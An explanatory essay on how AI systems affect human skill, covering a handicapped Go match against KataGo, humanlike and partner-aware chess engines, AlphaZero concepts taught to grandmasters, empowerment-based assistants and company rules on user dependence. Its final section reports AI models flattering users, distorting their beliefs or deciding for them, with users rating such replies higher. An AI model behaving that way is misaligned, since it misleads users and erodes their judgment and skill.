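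### A match with a head start

Nate Morse told Lantz that wealthy South Korean Go fans set up the match. Shin received a two-stone handicap in each of the three games. *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026) reports that he resigned the first game on July 17 after 245 moves. KataGo had opened with a very strange move, and Morse says Shin thought the engine was trying to exploit him instead of playing the best moves. He defended too much, then overcorrected and started a fight he couldn't win.

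Two days later Shin chose one of the longest opening sequences in Go. It fills a whole corner, which left KataGo less room to catch up, and he had already memorized the engine's responses to it. Midway through the game he still thought he would lose, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He won by 4.5 points and became the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game (천, 2026, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*). He won the third game on July 21 by 11.5 points.

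The size of the head start follows from what a move is worth. Moving first is an advantage of about half a move, so in an even game Black gives White around 7 points in compensation. A two-stone handicap adds a whole move to that, and White gets only half a point. If an early move is worth about 13 points, Black's lead is

1.5 × 13 − 0.5 = 19 points.

信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports that Shin started the third game with an 18.5-point lead and a 99 percent chance of winning. That percentage makes sense only if both sides play equally well from then on, since professionals win only about one in ten two-stone handicap games against the engine FineArt.

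Shin therefore gave up 14 points in the second game and 7 in the third. Seven points is about the compensation White gets in an even game, so Morse worked out that the same play would have made a close game with no handicap stones and no compensation. He didn't really believe it, and there is good reason to doubt it, because Shin was deliberately giving up part of his lead to keep the board simple. In an even game he would have had no lead to give up, and KataGo would not have needed to catch up.

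Three games are also too few to estimate Shin's chances well. His two wins are consistent with anything from about a 10 percent to a 99 percent chance of winning each game. If his chance had been the usual 10 percent, he would have won at least two games only about 3 percent of the time, so he probably had better odds than most professionals have against FineArt. But he also had five hours per game, while the casual games against FineArt allow a minute per move.

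The organizers had made things easier for Shin in other ways. KataGo had to stop calculating while he was thinking, and Morse believes that they also left off its handicap mode. The mode is for games in which the engine is behind against a weaker player and should not play as it would against an equal. KataGo's developers trained it by having copies that examined many continuations play copies that examined few. The stronger copies learned aggressive moves that the weaker ones could not work out how to answer.

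The sponsors plan to repeat the match every year with whoever is top-ranked, and to make KataGo gradually stronger. Morse guesses that they will first switch on the handicap mode and let the engine calculate during its opponent's turns, keeping the handicap at two stones. If the human wins again, they might try a game without handicap stones in which White gets no compensation. Amateurs can adjust the terms even more finely. For example, Morse plays KataGo from an empty board with 35 extra points.

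Adjustments like these can bring a hopeless contest close to even odds, where people are most motivated according to Atkinson's formula. The formula doesn't depend on why the odds are even, so a fair handicap can restore the motivation to try when the players are far from equal.

But a handicap also changes the game. Morse says that a person with a head start isn't really trying to beat the AI, only to stop anything from going badly wrong while the board fills up. That is useful practice in protecting a lead, but poor practice for playing another person, who starts level and makes mistakes that a good player must notice and punish.

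### Opponents that make human mistakes

The usual way to make a chess engine beatable is to limit how many moves ahead it can search, but chess players have long felt that an engine limited this way doesn't play like a weaker person. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) tested this impression by measuring how often an engine chose the move that a human had played.

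Limiting how far ahead the chess engine Stockfish searched made it weaker, but did not make it play like a weaker person. Researchers compared versions that searched to different depths with human games from Lichess, a free chess site, sorted by the players' ratings. The versions matched between 33 and 41 percent of human moves. Every version, including those that sites offer to beginners, matched strong players more often than weak ones. Even for weak players, the version that predicted their moves best was usually one of the strongest.

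The chess program Maia predicts the move a person would play. It uses the same kind of neural network as AlphaZero but learned from human games instead of games against itself. Each of its nine versions was trained on 12 million games between players of about the same rating. Maia does not search ahead, because searching made its predictions worse.

| Program | Rating of the players it predicted best | Moves predicted |
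|---|---:|---:|
| Stockfish, searching to depth 1 | 1900 | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, searching to depth 15 | 1900 | 41.1% |
| Leela, an open-source AlphaZero, strongest version | 1900 | 46.0% |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |

Maia also predicted bad mistakes better than Leela did. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained another network to predict whether a player's next move would lower their chances of winning by at least ten percentage points. A tutor could use this network to choose positions that a particular student is likely to get wrong.

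A program that always plays the move people are most likely to choose can play better than they do. Suppose that in each position 60 percent of weak players find the right move and the other 40 percent make many different mistakes. The most common move is then always the right one, so the program would never make a mistake. To play at the level of those players, it has to choose moves at random, in the proportions that they play them.

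Later programs predict human play better. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine versions with one model, trained on 169 million games, that takes both players' ratings as an input. *Playing Dumb* (2026) explains that this model imitates different levels by processing the same board differently depending on the rating. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) introduced Allie, which also imitates how long people think and when they resign. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) adapts Maia-2 to imitate individual players from a small number of games.

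*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, the latest version of Maia. In one test, it predicted 57.1 percent of human moves, compared with 55.9 percent for Allie, 52.0 percent for Maia-2 and 51.6 percent for the original Maia. No program could get close to 100 percent, because two players with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position. The same network design also made Leela more than 100 rating points stronger, so humanlike and superhuman opponents no longer require different kinds of network.

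Programs like Maia could fix the problem that Gaessler and Piezunka saw in early chess computers, which didn't make human mistakes. But these papers measure how well a program predicts moves, not whether anyone learns more from playing it. To test that, researchers could give club players either Maia or a weakened Stockfish, set so that everyone wins about half their games. After a few months, the researchers could compare how well each group did against people and how many in each were still playing. Maia might teach more without being any more fun, since players would still know they weren't playing a person.

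### Engines a weaker partner can follow

Chess players often play an engine's recommended move and then don't know how to continue. The move is best only for a player who can find the right moves to follow it. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) built engines that choose moves a weaker partner can follow up.

They tested the engines in two kinds of team chess. In the first, a coin flip before each move decides whether the strong or the weak partner plays it, and the two cannot consult. In the second, which people also play for fun, the strong partner names a type of piece and the weak one chooses a move for a piece of that type. The weak partner was always the version of Maia trained on players rated 1100, who are roughly in the bottom fifth on Lichess.

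Hamade and colleagues compared three designs with Leela, each paired with the same weak partner:

- One searched ahead using only Maia's own predictions, so it never considered moves that Maia found unnatural.
- One used Leela's judgment but averaged over who might make the next two moves.
- One was a copy of Leela that they trained further on games played in these teams.

All three designs beat Leela in both kinds of team chess. The second design did best in the coin-flip game, with 66.5 percent of the points. In ordinary chess against Leela, the second design scored only 14 percent and the first scored 0.5 percent, so being a good partner is a separate ability from playing well alone.

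The second design's own moves lowered its team's winning chances by an average of 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. But its weak partner's moves lowered them by only 3.37 points, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner. It played slightly worse so that the team could play better, as the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura says he does when he has a weaker partner. Some of the benefit, though, came from setting traps for the other team's weak player, which is not a useful kind of help.

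The partner in these experiments was a program, and a person may make different mistakes. The engines were also designed to win, not to teach. An engine that avoids every position its partner can't handle will win more games with that partner, but the partner will never learn to handle those positions. A good teacher would sometimes lead the partner into one on purpose.

Researchers have since applied the idea to language models. In *Tandem Training for Language Models* (2025), a strong model and a weaker one take turns at random to write an answer, and only the strong one learns from the result. The strong model quickly stopped using jargon that the weaker one couldn't continue from, and the pair still did better than the weaker model alone. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) passes control between the models at the level of single words. It also warns that a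 successful handover doesn't prove that the weaker model understands the reasoning. Likewise, a student can finish the last line of a proof because its form is familiar, without knowing why the earlier lines work.

This matters for the unreadable proofs that upset mathematicians in 2026. A lab could reward a model for proofs that a graduate student can take over halfway through and finish. The proofs would probably be longer or slower to find, but a student could take part in the work instead of only receiving the result.

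### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had found

Lisa Schut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, searched AlphaZero, the company's self-taught chess program, for ideas that people didn't already know. They tested whether four top grandmasters could learn these ideas and published the results in *PNAS* in 2025.

They began with positions in which AlphaZero preferred one line of play to another. For each line they recorded the activity inside its neural network as a long list of numbers, **z**. They then looked for a direction **v**, using as few of those numbers as possible, that separated the better lines from the worse:

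**v** · **z**<sub>better</sub> ≥ **v** · **z**<sub>worse</sub>.

Each direction that did this reliably was a candidate concept. These concepts had no names, but Schut and colleagues could illustrate each one with positions in which it was especially strong.

Most candidate concepts were useless for teaching, because they were already familiar or too obscure to learn. To check novelty, Schut and colleagues compared the network's activity on AlphaZero's games with its activity on human games, and kept concepts that fitted AlphaZero's games better. To check teachability, they trained a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero on a concept's example positions, and kept the concept only if that version then did better on new positions of the same kind.

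The grandmasters first attempted puzzles based on the remaining concepts, then studied further examples along with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally attempted new puzzles. Each round had 12 to 16 puzzles. All four improved, by about 6, 16, 25 and 42 percentage points, or one to five more puzzles each.

With so few puzzles, chance could explain much of this. A player who solves 40 percent of such puzzles will often score 20 percentage points higher or lower on the next dozen without having learned anything. All four improved, which is more impressive, but that would still happen one time in 16 if each had been equally likely to get better or worse.

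The study also had no control group. The grandmasters may have learned only to look harder for strange moves because the answers tended to be strange. Ruling this out would require showing other grandmasters equally surprising moves that don't share a concept, then giving them the same final test. Nobody checked whether the four used the ideas in their own games months later. Still, the study makes it plausible that experts can learn from a superhuman program's examples even when nobody can put the idea into words.

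People can do something similar with an ordinary engine if they use it to test their own ideas. Morse forms a theory, for example that a different move order would gain him half a point, and checks it with KataGo. If the engine shows a loss of three points instead, he tries to work out why. He thinks it's a mistake to look at the engine's answer first, because players then have no question left to ask. He also finds that weak players have become much too sure that a move is right when it matches KataGo's choice. So an AI tutor might do well to ask for the student's prediction before showing its own.

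### Assistants that widen people's choices

All these systems depend on identifying what the person is trying to do. This is easy in chess, but an assistant in a home or office often has to guess. Some researchers avoid guessing by training the assistant to increase the person's influence over what happens next, whatever her goal is. They call this influence empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined mathematically in 2005.

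If *s* is the present situation, *A* the person's action and *S′* the situation that follows, her empowerment is

*E*(*s*) = max *I*(*A*; *S′* | *s*),

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that the outcome reveals about the action. The maximum is over all the ways she could choose her actions. When each action leads to its own certain outcome, this is simply log<sub>2</sub> *N* for *N* possible outcomes.

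Suppose a woman who uses a wheelchair can open two of the eight doors in a corridor. Her empowerment is log<sub>2</sub> 2 = 1 bit. If a robot props open the other six, she can reach eight rooms and has 3 bits. If the robot instead pushes her to the kitchen whatever she does, she has 0 bits, even if she wanted to go there. Seligman and Maier's dogs also had 0 bits when they couldn't stop the shocks, because an outcome that is equally likely whatever one does carries no information about what one did.

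Vivek Myers and colleagues showed in 2024 how to estimate this quantity in larger problems with too many outcomes to count. They trained a model to predict future situations from a person's current action, and rewarded the assistant when the action made a big difference to the prediction. In tests with simulated people, the assistant was more helpful than those trained with earlier empowerment methods, both in a grid with obstacles and in the cooking game *Overcooked*.

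Evan Ellis, Myers and colleagues applied the idea to programming in 2025. Many coding assistants suggest as much code as they can, and the programmer has to delete what she doesn't want. Their assistant completes the parts that are easy to predict and stops where she has a real decision to make. In a study, 18 people preferred it to a strong alternative 78 percent of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31 percent more often, although it made 38 percent fewer of them. In a separate test, a simulated programmer succeeded nearly three times as often with it as with a more conventionally trained assistant.

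This can give people more options without making them more skilled, even though it looks like a good way to keep them in charge of their work. Empowerment measures what a person can do with the assistant present. Suppose a beginner can produce 16 different programs with help and only two alone. Her empowerment is 4 bits with the assistant and 1 bit without it. If a year of good teaching raises the number she can write alone to eight, her unaided empowerment rises to 3 bits, but the figure with the assistant may still be 4. Training an assistant to increase that figure does not reward it for teaching her.

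Developers could instead reward the assistant for what the user can do after it is switched off. That would be much harder to measure, because they would have to wait and then test the user. It would also change which help counts as good. Ellis and colleagues' assistant fills in easy, predictable code, which spares an expert tedious work but takes away practice that a beginner needs.

Options have a mixed effect on motivation too. In 2008 Erika Patall, Harris Cooper and Jorgianne Robinson pooled 41 studies and found that giving people choices raised their intrinsic motivation by about 0.3 standard deviations. This agrees with Deci and Ryan's claim that people need autonomy. But the chess students with a button for the best move had one more option than the others, and they practised less. Letting people choose which problem to work on probably motivates them, but letting them choose whether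 to skip the work may not.

Claire Yang, Maya Cakmak and Max Kleiman-Weiner found in simulations in 2025 that an assistant can increase one person's empowerment while reducing another's. For example, a robot scored only on one resident's options would get full marks for clearing her path, even if it did so by blocking her neighbour's door.

### What companies promise and what users reward

Two leading AI companies have published rules that cover dependence on AI. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models accepts the kinds of reliance that a person would "endorse on reflection". If someone asks for code and doesn't want to learn how to write it, Claude should just supply it. That changes if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't good for them. This is close to letting adults set their own limits for each task,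 but the model has to guess the limit when the user doesn't mention one.

In October 2025, OpenAI added a rule to its Model Spec that ChatGPT should support people's ties to the wider world and not encourage emotional reliance on itself. The rule addresses isolation more than lost skill. OpenAI has addressed learning mainly through a separate study mode that asks guiding questions, and Google and Anthropic offer similar modes. These modes depend on students choosing them over the ordinary chatbot, which is a click away.

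Evidence on whether models behave as these documents intend is limited. In 2025, Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues built a test called HumanAgencyBench. One part of it checks whether an assistant encourages learning when a user has shown that she wants to learn. They found low to moderate support for people's agency overall, with large differences between companies. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding manipulation of users' values. The requests were artificial, and another AI model graded the replies. The companies have since replaced the models, so the ranking may be out of date. But the test shows that a developer can measure this behavior before releasing a model.

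In a January 2026 paper, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic analyzed 1.5 million real conversations for signs that Claude might be distorting users' beliefs or making their decisions for them. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but had become more common over time. An AI classifier rated the conversations for the potential for harm rather than actual harm, and the study did not measure whether anyone lost a skill.

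Its most worrying finding is that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more of this potential. Companies use ratings to improve their models, so they may train a model to break its own published rules. Something similar happened at OpenAI, which in April 2025 withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

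Ratings favour instant answers even when nobody is being flattered, as the earlier example of the student shows. She would learn more by working alone, but the benefit comes long after she has rated the reply. A company that trains on today's ratings will give her the answer. If it gives her a hint instead, she may go to a competitor, and the company will never see what she learned.

Some sellers have a stronger incentive to improve their users' skills. A chess site can advertise that its members' ratings go up, and a school can refuse to buy a tutor that doesn't raise scores on unaided exams. Employers have some reason to pay for training, though less if staff are likely to leave. This incentive is weakest for general chatbots, because the same person uses them both to learn statistics and to get forms filled in, and the company doesn't see any exam results.

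A company could ask users a month after helping them whether they were glad of the help, and train its models on their answers. This would identify help that users regretted, but it would often miss lost skill. The Turkish students who used the ordinary chatbot, for example, didn't notice that they had learned less. To find out what people had learned, the company would have to persuade some of them to take a test without its product.
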